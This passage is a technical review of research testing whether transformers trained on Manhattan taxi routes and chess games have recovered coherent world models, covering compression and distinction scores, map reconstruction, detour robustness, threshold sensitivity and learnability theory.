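All three models are very good at navigating. The researchers gave each model origin-destination pairs that were not in its training data and took the most probable token at every step. Between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. For the noisy model, 94% of routes were the shortest on one of the 50 altered maps.

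The test scores of Vafa and colleagues are below. Their standard errors are 0.02 or less.

| Model | Next-token test | State probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest-path | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest-path | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
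| Random-walk | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True street map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores of 1.00 on the next-token test are rounded, and no model was perfect. The test is harder here than in cumulative Connect-4. An intersection has 2.15 exits on average, so picking one of the eight compass labels at random would be right about 27% of the time. The models have clearly learned a lot about which streets exist. They look equally good on this test, and their state-probe scores are within eight points of each other, but the compression and distinction tests separate the random-walk model sharply from the other two.

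Some sources give higher compression scores of 0.19, 0.07 and 0.68, which come from an earlier version of the paper. In 2026, Beckmann and colleagues ran the original code on the same three models and measured 0.10, 0.05 and 0.52, which supports the later scores.

### Reading the two shortest-path models

A model can get low distinction scores even if its map is perfect. For example, a navigator that accepts only the shortest route to the destination can score poorly on precision and recall, like the model that always fills column A first. No boundary sequence is the beginning of another, so a single route can begin with at most one of them. If the true boundary between two intersections has ten sequences, this navigator's recall is at most 1/10.

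The shortest-path model's recall of 0.20 and precision of 0.35 are therefore compatible with an accurate map and a habit of taking only a narrow range of routes. Its compression score is harder to explain this way. After two prefixes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination, the perfect navigator would accept the same remaining route and pass the test, while the real model fails about nine times in ten.

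Vafa and colleagues found that the shortest-path model does worse on compression at intersections with more two-way streets. They do not explain the pattern, but U-turns could be part of the reason. A shortest route never goes straight back along the street it came by, so a model trained on such routes would learn to reject that turn. Which turn counts as going back depends on the direction of arrival. A taxi that arrived heading north would have to turn south to go back, while for one that arrived from the west, south is an ordinary right turn. A model that had learned to reject U-turns would accept different continuations after the two prefixes, even though the street map allows the same ones. This could happen more often at intersections with more two-way streets.

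The prefixes are also unlike the shortest-path model's training data, because they are random walks, and a long random walk is rarely a shortest route. That data included no examples of what to do after a taxi has driven in circles.

### The random-walk model's split result

That explanation doesn't apply to the random-walk model, since its training data consisted of random walks. It distinguishes different intersections almost perfectly but fails the compression test for half of the states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it often fails to merge prefixes that lead to the same state.

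However, the distinction test rarely looks more than a few turns ahead, so it has little chance to find mistakes the model makes much later in the route. The compression test follows every continuation to its end, which may be dozens of turns away. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next token, the same model passed every time.

The scoring rule magnifies rare errors too, since a single rejection fails a pair. With 30 continuations of 50 turns on average, the model has to accept about 1,500 tokens. If each token had an independent chance of one in 2,000 of being below the threshold, the share of pairs that pass would be

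(1 − 1/2000)^1500 ≈ 0.47.

A model could score about 0.5 even if its predictions were consistent on 99.95% of tokens. The real errors are not independent, so this calculation only shows how strict the rule is.

Many of the errors come after the model has made an illegal turn. In further runs of the compression test, Beckmann and colleagues found that about 28% of 21,000 continuations generated by the random-walk model contained one. A pair with such a continuation passes only if the model also accepts the illegal turn, and every turn after it, following the second prefix. These failures are real faults, because a model that had recovered the map would never produce those turns.

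### Drawing the map that a model's routes imply

A compression score of 0.50 gives little idea of what a model gets wrong. For a street map, a more direct way to see the errors is to take many of the model's routes and try to draw a map on which all of them would be possible.

Vafa and colleagues drew 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination for each model, keeping only pairs that a legal route of fewer than 100 moves could connect. They then sampled one route per pair. The model drew each turn at random according to its probabilities, so it occasionally took unlikely turns.

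The intersections stay fixed at their true positions, and the map begins with no streets. Each intersection may have at most four or eight exits, depending on the setting, and no two of its exits may share a compass label. An added street may span at most half a mile, or one mile in a looser setting. True streets always take priority. The algorithm processes the routes one at a time, starting each at its origin. For every turn in the route, it does the following.

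1. If the map already has a street with this label from the current intersection, follow it.
2. If not, and the intersection already has the maximum number of exits, give up on this route and go on to the next.
3. If there is room and the real Manhattan has such a street, add it to the map and follow it.
4. If the real Manhattan has no such street, consider every intersection within the distance limit as a possible end point. For each, count how many of the route's next turns could follow without a further false street. Add a false street to the intersection with the highest count, and follow it.

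When the turns run out, the algorithm checks whether the taxi is at its destination. If it isn't, the route counts as a failure.

For example, suppose a model's route from P to Z is N, NW, E, E. A real street leads north from P to Q, so the algorithm adds it. No street leaves Q to the northwest. Among the intersections near Q, R has a street to the east but no second one after it, whereas S has two eastward streets in a row, ending at Z. The algorithm therefore draws a false street from Q to S and labels it NW, because S accounts for both remaining turns and R for only one. S could even lie southeast of Q, since the algorithm doesn't require a street's direction to match its label.

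These choices favour the model. If every route were valid, the algorithm would draw only real streets, and it adds a false street only when a route cannot continue without one. Even so, the maps look little like Manhattan. They contain streets that cross over many others and streets with impossible orientations, such as one labelled NW that runs east. MIT's news article on the study, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), describes hundreds of extra streets laid over the grid.

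Some routes could not be made to fit. Two routes can contradict each other, for example. If a model gives the single turn E both for a trip from v₁ to v₂ and for a trip from v₁ to v₃, no map with one eastward exit at v₁ can fit both. Vafa and colleagues report how many of the 6,400 routes failed under each setting.

| Model | 4 exits, ½ mile | 8 exits, ½ mile | 4 exits, 1 mile | 8 exits, 1 mile |
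|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path | 1,513 | 1,435 | 1,334 | 1,174 |
| Noisy shortest-path | 2,213 | 1,869 | 1,935 | 1,702 |
| Random-walk | 1,987 | 1,491 | 1,905 | 1,323 |

Looser limits let more routes fit on the map, but between 18% and 27% still fail under the loosest limits. A failed route can still change the map, because the published pseudocode does not remove the false streets it added before the route failed.

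The paper counts about 20% of the random-walk model's routes as invalid, which would be 1,280 routes, but more than that failed under every setting. With a limit of four exits, a valid route can fail because false streets from earlier routes may have used up the exits it needs. This cannot happen with a limit of eight, one for each compass label, so the 1,491 failures in that column imply that at least 23% of the routes were invalid.

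This is far more than the 1% of invalid routes that the same model produced on the original test trips. The trips used to build the map are harder. On random pairs of intersections, the three models' share of valid routes fell from more than 95% to between 65% and 80%. For the random-walk model, Beckmann and colleagues found that the destination on these trips is a median of 32 moves away, compared with nine in training. The model still reached it on 81% of trips and made an illegal turn on only 8.5%. Over routes of 50 to 90 turns, one or two illegal turns per thousand would produce that 8.5%, which is consistent with a near-perfect next-token score.

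Unfamiliar trips can't fully explain the false streets. Vafa and colleagues also drew maps from 50,000 routes between start and end points chosen in the same way as in training. More than 95% of those routes were valid, but the errors in the rest still made the maps incoherent. The models can't be ranked by the number of false streets on their maps. The random-walk model's routes are longer, so its map shows more streets for the same number of routes.

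### The control with corrupted routes

A model with a perfect map might still occasionally give a wrong direction, and each error would add a false street to the drawing. To see what that would look like, Vafa and colleagues took routes that were valid on the true map and, in some of them, replaced the label of one turn with a random one. They chose each route with a probability equal to the model's rate of invalid routes, which they put at 25% for the shortest-path model, 35% for the noisy model and 20% for the random-walk model. Then they ran the same algorithm on the routes.

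The map from the damaged routes was much closer to the real Manhattan than the random-walk model's map. The researchers inferred that the model's errors are not just a few slips in transcribing a correct map. They compared the maps by eye and did not measure the difference, but it is clear in their pictures. The control also allowed for more errors than the model made, since about 20% of its routes contain a wrong label, whereas Beckmann and colleagues found an illegal turn in only 8.5% of the random-walk model's trips.

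The control does rule out isolated slips of this kind. In a damaged route, every turn after the wrong label is still correct for a taxi that took the original street. The algorithm looks for the end point that fits the most later turns, and the original next intersection usually fits all of them. A typical damaged route therefore adds one short false street to the map, between neighbouring intersections.

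A navigator can also go wrong by losing its place. Suppose a driver has a flawless map but believes the taxi is six blocks from where it really is. The driver's next turns are legal at the imagined position but may be illegal at the true one, so the algorithm has to draw a street from the true position to somewhere near the imagined one. A few such errors would cover the reconstructed map with long streets at odd angles, even though the driver's own map is correct. The control has no errors of this type, so comparison with it cannot distinguish a bad map from a good map with a lost driver. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the random-walk model's network, which favours the lost-driver explanation for that model.

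### Forced detours

A coherent map should matter most when something unexpected happens, so Vafa and colleagues simulated detours. They gave a model an origin and destination from the test set and took its most probable token at each step. With a fixed probability p, they replaced that token with another legal one. The model then had to continue from the sequence that included the imposed turn.

In a *random* detour, the replacement was a random legal token. In an *adversarial* detour, it was the legal token to which the model assigned the lowest probability. After each detour, the researchers made sure that a legal route to the destination still existed within the 100-move limit, so a navigator with the true map could always succeed. The table gives the share of valid routes.

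| Detours | Model | p = 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest-path | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Noisy shortest-path | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random-walk | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest-path | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Noisy shortest-path | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
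| Adversarial | Random-walk | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest-path test routes average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the chance that a typical route meets at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁸, or about 32%. The other routes run exactly as they would have without the test. Since the share of valid routes fell by 30 points, nearly every route that met a detour must have failed. One detour was usually enough to make the model fail, even though it finds the shortest route 97% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the noisy model. Its routes are longer, so about 40% of them meet a detour at this rate, and its share of valid routes fell by 44 points with random detours and 32 with adversarial ones.

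The standard errors, up to 0.05, imply that each figure comes from only about 100 routes, so small differences between cells are not meaningful. This includes the random-walk model's apparent improvement from 0.99 to 1.00. The gap between that model and the other two is far too large to be chance.

In MIT's article, Keyon Vafa says accuracy falls to 67% "if we close just 1 percent of the possible streets". The 67% figure comes from the earlier version of the paper, and the published table has 69%. The experiment overruled the model on about one turn in a hundred rather than closing streets, so a street that was unavailable at one moment could be used again later in the same ride. The article also reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail. That is true of the two shortest-path models, but the random-walk model lost no measurable accuracy until the tester overruled at least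 half of its choices.

With adversarial detours at 75%, a tester trying to lead the taxi astray chooses its move three quarters of the time for most of the trip. Beckmann and colleagues ran this version on 10,000 trips with the random-walk model. The imposed moves pushed the taxi away from its destination until it was a median of about 30 moves away after 60 moves. By then, few moves remained, and the tester had fewer options because the destination had to stay within reach. The taxi then had to find its way back. The model stopped at the destination on 63.6% of trips, made an illegal turn on 25.6%, and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%. The success rate is higher than the original 51%, which came from a far smaller sample.

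### What the agreement between detours and scores can establish

The random-walk model has the best compression and distinction scores and also handles detours best. Vafa and colleagues take this agreement between the scores and detour performance as evidence that their tests effectively measure whether a model has recovered its world. The shortest-path model alone is enough to show that high accuracy on ordinary routes does not rule out collapse on altered ones. Its next-token score is 1.00, but it completes no trips when half of its turns are overruled.

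Three models give little evidence about whether compression and distinction scores predict robustness. Two unrelated measures would still pick the same best model out of three one time in three. The other two models both do poorly, with no clear order between them to check. The shortest-path model is slightly ahead on compression and the noisy model is slightly ahead on distinction recall, while their detour results are nearly the same apart from one cell.

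The state probe also scores the random-walk model highest, at 0.99 against 0.91 and 0.92 for the other two. Its gap is narrower than that of the new tests, but the order is the same, so the detour results do not show that the new tests predict robustness better than the old probe does. The random-walk model's compression failures did not make it fragile at moderate detour rates. It failed for half of the states but still completed every trip when 10% of its turns were overruled.

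The detour results could also agree with the compression and distinction tests only because both use random turns, even if neither measurement depends on how good the models' maps are. A random detour is a random legal turn, and the random-walk model's training data contain nothing else. For a model trained on shortest routes, the same turn produces a sequence unlike anything in its data. The prefixes in the compression and distinction tests are also random walks, so both measurements use sequences that are unfamiliar to the two shortest-path models but fairly familiar to the random-walk model.

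A better check would compare models trained on the same kind of route but with different scores. Beckmann and colleagues provide one such comparison, using a much narrower network that was also trained on random walks. Its compression score was almost the same as the original random-walk model's (0.523 versus 0.524), but it completed more trips under the harshest adversarial detours (77.5% versus 63.1%).

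## How much the settings change the verdict

The taxi models' compression scores of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 depend on several choices that automata theory doesn't determine. Vafa and colleagues used an acceptance threshold of 1%, let continuations run to the end of the ride, generated 30 per pair, and counted a pair as failed after a single rejection. When they repeated the tests with other settings, changing the threshold alone made the random-walk model's score range from 0.16 to 0.99.

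### The acceptance threshold

The table gives all three scores at four values of ε.

| Score | Model | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | Shortest-path | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| | Noisy shortest-path | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| | Random-walk | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Distinction precision | Shortest-path | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
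| | Noisy shortest-path | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| | Random-walk | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | Shortest-path | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| | Noisy shortest-path | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| | Random-walk | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.11 |

These runs used fewer states than the main experiment, and their standard errors are as high as 0.06, so the random-walk model's 0.46 at the default threshold is consistent with the 0.50 in the main results.

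Lowering the threshold makes a model accept more tokens. At a threshold of zero, a real network accepts every token and scores the same as the uniform guesser, with a compression score of 1 and a recall of 0. At a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk model has already moved most of the way to those scores.

The random-walk model's recall collapses because illegal turns start to count as accepted. To find a true boundary sequence, the model has to reject the sequence after the second prefix, where its last turn is illegal. It rejects 97% of these sequences at a threshold of 10⁻⁴, but only 11% at 10⁻⁶, so for most of them the illegal turn has a probability between one in a million and one in ten thousand. A taxi following the model would almost never take such a turn, but at the lowest threshold the turn counts as part of the map.

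Compression rises instead because the model almost never samples tokens near the lower threshold. A pair fails when a sampled token's probability is above ε after the first prefix and below it after the second. With ε at 0.1, a legal turn fails the pair if its probability is 0.12 after the first prefix and 0.08 after the second, and the model samples such a turn about one time in eight when it is available. With ε at 10⁻⁶, even a turn with a probability of one in a thousand appears only once or twice among the 1,500 or so tokens sampled for a pair, if it is available at every step. It fails the pair only if its probability is a thousand times lower after the second prefix.

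The failures at ε = 0.1 are real inconsistencies, but they are not necessarily mistakes about streets. In the random-walk data, the chance of each next turn depends only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of turns so far. Both prefixes in the compression test have the same length, so a model that had learned these chances exactly would assign the same probabilities after both and pass at any threshold. The random-walk model has learned them only approximately. At a high threshold, small differences in the probability it assigns to a legal turn can change whether it accepts that turn.

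The same model's distinction scores hardly change for thresholds between 0.1 and 10⁻⁴, a thousandfold range, because over short continuations its probabilities for legal and illegal turns are so far apart that almost any threshold between them gives the same answer. Its compression score rises from 0.16 to 0.79 over that range, so a single compression score for this model means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

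The two shortest-path models score poorly on distinction at every threshold. Their precision never exceeds 0.48 and their recall never exceeds 0.34, although their compression scores reach 0.70. At the lowest threshold, their recall is still higher than the random-walk model's, probably because training on shortest routes pushed the probability of many other turns, legal and illegal, below one in a million.

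### Accepting the top tokens instead

A tester can also define acceptance by rank. Under a *top-k* rule, the model accepts its k most probable tokens. Under a *top-p* rule, it accepts the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. Suppose a model gives N a probability of 0.50, E 0.42, S 0.075 and W 0.005. A threshold of 0.01 accepts N, E and S. Top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.90 both accept only N and E. Top-p with p = 0.999 accepts all four.

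The next table compares the random-walk model with the better of the other two models on each score.

| Rule | Compression: random-walk / best other | Distinction precision: random-walk / best other | Distinction recall: random-walk / best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.40 / 0.14 | 0.69 / 0.35 | 0.30 / 0.17 |
| k = 2 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.93 / 0.32 | 0.73 / 0.23 |
| k = 4 | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.98 / 0.41 | 0.51 / 0.33 |
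| p = 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.94 / 0.20 |
| p = 0.99 | 0.54 / 0.22 | 1.00 / 0.39 | 1.00 / 0.24 |
| p = 0.999 | 0.73 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 0.31 |

Top-k works poorly on a street map because the number of legal turns varies between intersections while k stays fixed. With k = 1, the model rejects every legal turn but one. With k = 4, it has to accept at least two illegal tokens at an intersection with two exits. Even a model with a perfect map would lose recall under both settings. The random-walk model's recall is highest at k = 2, which is also the median number of exits.

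Near-ties can also make a correct model fail. In the two-column game, suppose a model has learned the rules exactly but gives A a probability of 0.51 after AB and 0.49 after BA. With k = 1 it accepts only A after the first prefix and only B after the second, so it fails the compression test. It would pass with any threshold below 0.49. On the street map, a top-2 rule has the same problem wherever three legal turns are about equally likely. This may be why the random-walk model's compression score is lower at k = 2 than at k = 1. Another reason is that with k = 1 the model can generate only one route from each prefix, so all 30 samples are the same and the test has far fewer chances to find an error.

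Top-p adapts to the number of plausible turns and gives results similar to the threshold's. A larger p raises compression, as a lower ε does, but no value in the table is extreme enough to reduce recall.

The random-walk model keeps its lead in nearly all ten settings, which are four thresholds and six rank-based rules. It has the best distinction precision in all ten, the best compression score in nine (it ties with the shortest-path model at k = 2), and the best recall in every setting except ε = 10⁻⁶. Some of these gaps are within sampling error, since the standard errors for the rank-based rules reach 0.08. The order of the two shortest-path models varies between settings, but the differences between them are mostly smaller than the error.

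### Length of the continuations

The random-walk model scores 100% on compression with single-token continuations and 50% with full ones. Lengthening a continuation can only give the model more chances to fail, because the longer continuation includes every shorter one it starts with.

The tester's choice of destinations matters for the same reason. Beckmann and colleagues found that this model's compression score falls steeply for more distant destinations, even if the prefixes stay the same. The 50% figure is an average over one mix of short and long rides, and a tester who drew nearby destinations would report a better score for the same network.

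The length limit also determines which true boundary sequences count toward distinction recall. In the two-column game, the boundary from A to B is {BB, ABB, BAB}. With a limit of one token, no sequence is short enough to count, so recall is 0/0. With a limit of two, only BB counts, and the alternator, which never repeats a token, scores 0/1. With a limit of three, it scores 1/3. Vafa and colleagues report that the taxi results are robust for limits of five tokens or more.

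### Number of samples

On the street map, the number of generated continuations affects compression and distinction precision, but not recall. Vafa and colleagues varied this number only for the shortest-path model. Its compression score was 0.14 with 10 continuations, 0.12 with 20 and 0.10 with 30, and its distinction precision was 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. None of these differences exceeds the sampling error.

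The small drop in compression shows that pairs of prefixes differ greatly in how likely they are to fail on a given continuation. If every pair had the same chance of failing on each continuation, a score of 0.10 with 30 samples would imply 0.46 with 10, because 0.10^(1/3) ≈ 0.46. The measured score was 0.14. Most pairs fail within the first ten continuations, and most of the rest pass all 30. This model's failures are large enough to detect with few samples, so more sampling would change the score little.

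The random-walk model could behave quite differently. If all its pairs were equally reliable, a score of 0.50 with 30 samples would correspond to 0.79 with 10 and 0.10 with 100. If half its pairs always passed and the rest always failed, the score would be 0.50 with any number of samples. Repeating the test with 10 and 100 samples would show whether the model is closer to being slightly unreliable about most states or badly wrong about some.

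### How strict the all-or-nothing rule is

A single rejection is enough to fail a pair, so the same error rate causes more failures on long rides than on short ones. If the model rejects each token independently with probability r and the ride has n moves left, the model passes a share (1 − r)^(30n) of its pairs. The next table compares rides with 60 moves left and rides with 10.

| Chance of rejecting a token | Pairs that pass, 60 moves left | Pairs that pass, 10 moves left |
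|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 1 in 2,600 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

This illustrates the rule and is not a finding about any taxi model. The sample counts above show that the shortest-path model's pairs differ widely. At a rate of 1 in 2,600, the same model would score 0.50 or 0.89, depending on how far the taxi still has to go.

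Trained networks can pass under this rule. With the same threshold and the same 30 samples, Vafa and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.98 for a transformer trained on random games of Othello. Among 1,000 random games, two rarely share a board after about the eighth move, so the shared boards leave more than 50 moves to play, about as many as in a long taxi ride. The Othello prefixes are easier, though, because such short openings occur many times in the training data.

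A graded score would separate failures that the rule treats as equal. One pair may fail because the model rejects a single turn near the end of one continuation, and another because it rejects the first token of all 30. Both score 0, but they would differ in the share of continuations accepted, which is the measure Zhong and colleagues use. A tester could also record how many tokens the model accepts before the first rejection, and whether the rejected token was legal. A legal token means the model wrongly rejected a real street after one prefix, while an illegal one means it accepted a nonexistent street after the other.

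The strict rule has a justification, since recovery allows no exceptions. Averaging over tokens brings back the problem the test was meant to solve. One rejection in 2,600 tokens becomes 99.96% agreement, which looks as reassuring as the guesser's score in cumulative Connect-4. The two kinds of score are most useful when reported together.

### The objection that the threshold is arbitrary

Balogh and Jelasity object to deciding which continuations a model accepts, because the answer depends on a threshold that they call "ad hoc". Their own test searches for legal chess games that make a model choose an illegal move. It uses only the move the model chooses, so it needs no threshold, and one illegal choice proves that the model is not sound.

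Vafa and colleagues had in effect answered part of this objection in 2024. They acknowledge that changing ε trades one kind of error for another, but point out that no value they tried makes any of the models coherent. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the random-walk model has near-perfect compression but misses 89% of the true boundary. At ε = 0.1, it has perfect recall but fails 84% of the compression pairs.

That reply supports the claim that the models have not recovered the map, but not any particular estimate of how far they fall short. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the random-walk model scores 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97, and with p = 0.999 it scores 0.73, 1.00 and 1.00. If either setting had been the default, the headline result would have been that the model fails to merge prefixes for about a quarter of states, not half. There is also a hundredfold gap between the published thresholds of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. Within that gap, compression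 may rise well above 0.79 before recall collapses, but nobody has published a run there.

A tester who searches for illegal moves also has to choose a *decoding policy*, the rule for turning the model's probabilities into a move. Balogh and Jelasity mostly had the model play its most probable token, then repeated the experiment with random draws from its top four. For a model trained on ten million random games, an attack that always answers with the legal move the model rates least likely succeeded in 52% of games under the first policy and 94% under the second. The success rate of their strongest attack barely changed, from 97% to 96%, so the conclusion that the model is unsound does not depend on the policy. But a test of soundness does not check whether the model allows every legal move.

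### Comparing probabilities directly

Another way to avoid the threshold is to measure both requirements, merging and separating, in probabilities. Laufer and Kleinberg do this in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, which defines what it means for a model to (ε, δ)-match an automaton. Here ε limits how much the model's behaviour may differ between prefixes, whereas in the taxi study it was the probability above which a token counts as accepted.

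The definition requires the model's behaviour to differ by at most ε after any two prefixes that lead to the same state. After prefixes that lead to different states, the probabilities the model gives to the continuations that the automaton treats differently must diverge by at least δ. A good match has a small ε and a large δ. Laufer and Kleinberg introduce a quantity called *Myhill-Nerode Divergence* to measure how well a model distinguishes valid continuations from invalid ones.

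The two-column game shows what changes. The continuation BB is legal after A and illegal after B. Suppose a model gives it a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after A. After B, the model gives the first B a probability of 0.5 and the second, which no longer fits, a probability of 0.02, so the whole continuation has a probability of 0.01. With an acceptance threshold of 0.01 per token, the model accepts BB after both prefixes and misses this boundary sequence. With a threshold of 0.05, it finds it. The difference in probability is 0.24 in either case. (A plain difference is the simplest possible measure, and it serves here only to show the idea.)

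Matching probabilities is in one respect a stricter requirement than recovery. If AB and BA lead to the same state, a model that plays A 90% of the time after AB and 10% of the time after BA still accepts both legal moves after each prefix, which is all recovery requires there. But its probabilities after the two prefixes are so different that it would match the automaton only with a large ε. A model trained on human games might do this for harmless reasons, if players who reach a position by one route tend to continue differently from those who reach it by another.

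Probability mass also gives little weight to rare continuations. If a model errs on one continuation in a thousand, a plain difference in probability changes by about a thousandth, but the pair can fail under the all-or-nothing rule. Laufer and Kleinberg tried their measure on transformers trained on synthetic languages, not on the taxi models, so no network has scores from both methods. A tester can report the values of ε and δ a model achieves without first choosing a cutoff, though someone must still judge which values are good enough.

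### What to report with the scores

Anyone publishing compression and distinction scores should state:

- the acceptance rule, with results at several thresholds, including one low enough for recall to start falling
- how the tester drew the states and prefixes, how long the continuations were, and how far away the goal was
- the longest true boundary sequence the test could include
- how many pairs and continuations the tester used, and whether each pair was run in both directions
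- whether one rejection fails a pair, along with the share of continuations accepted
- how empty boundaries count
- whether the tokens behind the failures were legal
- what a model with the exact rules and one that ignores the state would score under the same settings

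## Searching for legal games that make a chess model err

Balogh and Jelasity's chess test does not need the threshold because it uses only the move a model plays. An opponent plays legal moves against the model and tries to reach a position where the model makes an illegal move.

### Soundness and recovery

Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a legal prefix s, and m(s) the move the model plays there. Balogh and Jelasity define a model as sound if

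m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal prefix s after which at least one move is legal.

Recovery is a stronger property than soundness. A model that has recovered the rules gives positive probability to legal tokens and no others, so its most probable token is always legal, and the model is sound if it plays that token. A sound model may still not have recovered the rules, as with the model that fills column A before column B.

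The definition also applies to worlds that no finite automaton can describe, such as languages with arbitrarily deep nested brackets. A search for illegal moves can disprove soundness but not prove it, because chess has far too many legal games to try them all.

### What a learner can achieve from examples alone

Balogh and Jelasity chose soundness partly because of two theoretical results, one negative and one positive. The negative one comes from Mark Gold, who in 1967 studied a learner that sees only legal strings from an unknown language, one at a time, and can't ask questions. A language here is a set of strings. After each example, the learner guesses a language from a known list of candidates. It *identifies the language in the limit* if its guesses are always right from some point on. Gold proved that no learner can do this for every regular language, that is, every language a finite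 automaton can describe.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a version of the proof with sets of integers. Suppose the candidates include "all integers", "all integers from 0 up", "all integers from −1 up", and so on. An adversary shows the learner 0, 1, 2 and onwards until the learner guesses "from 0 up", then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on. If the learner fails to make one of these guesses, the adversary keeps counting upwards, and the learner never identifies the set it is being shown. If the learner makes all of them, the adversary eventually shows every integer, so the true set is "all integers" and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely many times.

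Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task so that the learner only has to produce new strings that belong to the language, not name it. They proved that one algorithm can do this in the limit for any countable list of candidate languages, provided each is infinite.

A simple case shows why generating strings from a language is easier than identifying the language. Suppose the true language is either all strings or all strings of even length. Any number of even-length examples fits both candidates, so no fixed number of examples is enough to identify the true one. A generator that produces only even-length strings produces only valid strings from the start, whichever candidate is true. But if the true language is all strings, this generator never produces the odd-length ones.

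With infinitely many candidates, generating from the first one that contains all the examples so far can fail, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains. If a candidate listed before the true language contains that whole language plus some illegal strings, no legal example will ever contradict it, so the generator will never move past it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by looking for candidates that fit the examples and are contained in every earlier candidate that fits them. The algorithm generates from the last such candidate in the part of the list it has reached. Eventually the examples rule out every candidate listed before the true language that does not contain it, and the true language then qualifies. From then on, the algorithm generates from either the true language or a subset of it, so all its strings are legal. They may come from an ever narrower part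 of the language, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to *mode collapse*, the tendency of some generative models to produce only a few kinds of output.

Soundness also requires the model to make a legal move after prefixes someone else chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a version of their result in which the adversary supplies a prompt that the learner must complete. For regular and context-free languages, the prompt only needs to have at least one new legal completion.

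Balogh and Jelasity conclude from this work that a model both sound and complete is "theoretically impossible to learn from samples", while a sound one is possible. The impossibility claim is too strong for a particular game or city. Gold's theorem is about a single learner that must succeed on every language in an infinite family. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that identification in the limit is always possible when the list of candidates is finite, and there are only finitely many automata with a fixed set of tokens and at most, say, 21 million states. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out recovering the map of Manhattan. The two results do show that legal examples alone can be enough to learn a sound model in cases where they are not enough to recover the true one.

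### When the examples list every legal next token

*Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) studies a learner that sees legal strings and, at every step, the full set of tokens that could legally come next. Exact next-token prediction requires getting these sets right. The extra labels make some simple rules much easier to learn. If a rule fixes certain bits of an N-bit string and leaves the others free, one example with these labels reveals it, whereas learning it from strings labelled only legal or illegal takes a number of examples proportional to N.

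For automata in general, Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the labels don't make efficient learning possible. They start with any automaton that accepts some strings of N bits and rejects the rest, and turn it into a world whose sequences have N + 1 bits. The first N bits can be anything. The last bit can always be 1, but it can be 0 only if the original automaton accepts the first N bits.

The labels are the same for every string until the last step, so the only useful one is whether 0 is legal at the end, which is the original automaton's yes-or-no answer. An efficient learner for the new world would therefore be an efficient learner for the old one. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1994 that such a learner could be used to invert the RSA encryption function and to factor Blum integers, a type of product of two large primes. The result covers neural networks too, because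 it holds whatever form the learner's predictions take. It also corrects a 2023 workshop paper in which Bhattamishra and colleagues argued that learning from these labels was feasible.

A model that always plays 1 is sound in all of these worlds, even though it has learned nothing about the automaton. The only hard part is knowing whether 0 is also legal, which matters for recovery but not for soundness. The proof is also a worst-case result, so it shows that no efficient method works for all automata but leaves open whether a network can learn the rules of chess or a street map.

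The result assumes that no efficient algorithm for ordinary computers can invert RSA or factor these integers. As of early December 2026, that assumption appears to hold, though with less certainty than a few weeks earlier. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The accompanying guidance from the National Security Agency still suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Wang (2026) writes in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the discovery concerns elliptic curves, a different basis for encryption, and does not affect RSA, but this has not been officially confirmed. Britain's cybersecurity agency declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The attack on lattice-based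 encryption that Anthropic published the same week is separate, since it concerns other problems and needs a quantum computer. If RSA were broken, the proof would no longer support the hardness result, but that alone would not provide an efficient way to learn automata.

### Five opponents

In the chess test, the opponent plays White and the model plays Black. The opponent scores each of its legal moves and plays the one with the highest score. It wins if the model replies with an illegal move or ends a game that isn't over. Balogh and Jelasity compare five opponents, which differ only in how they score moves.

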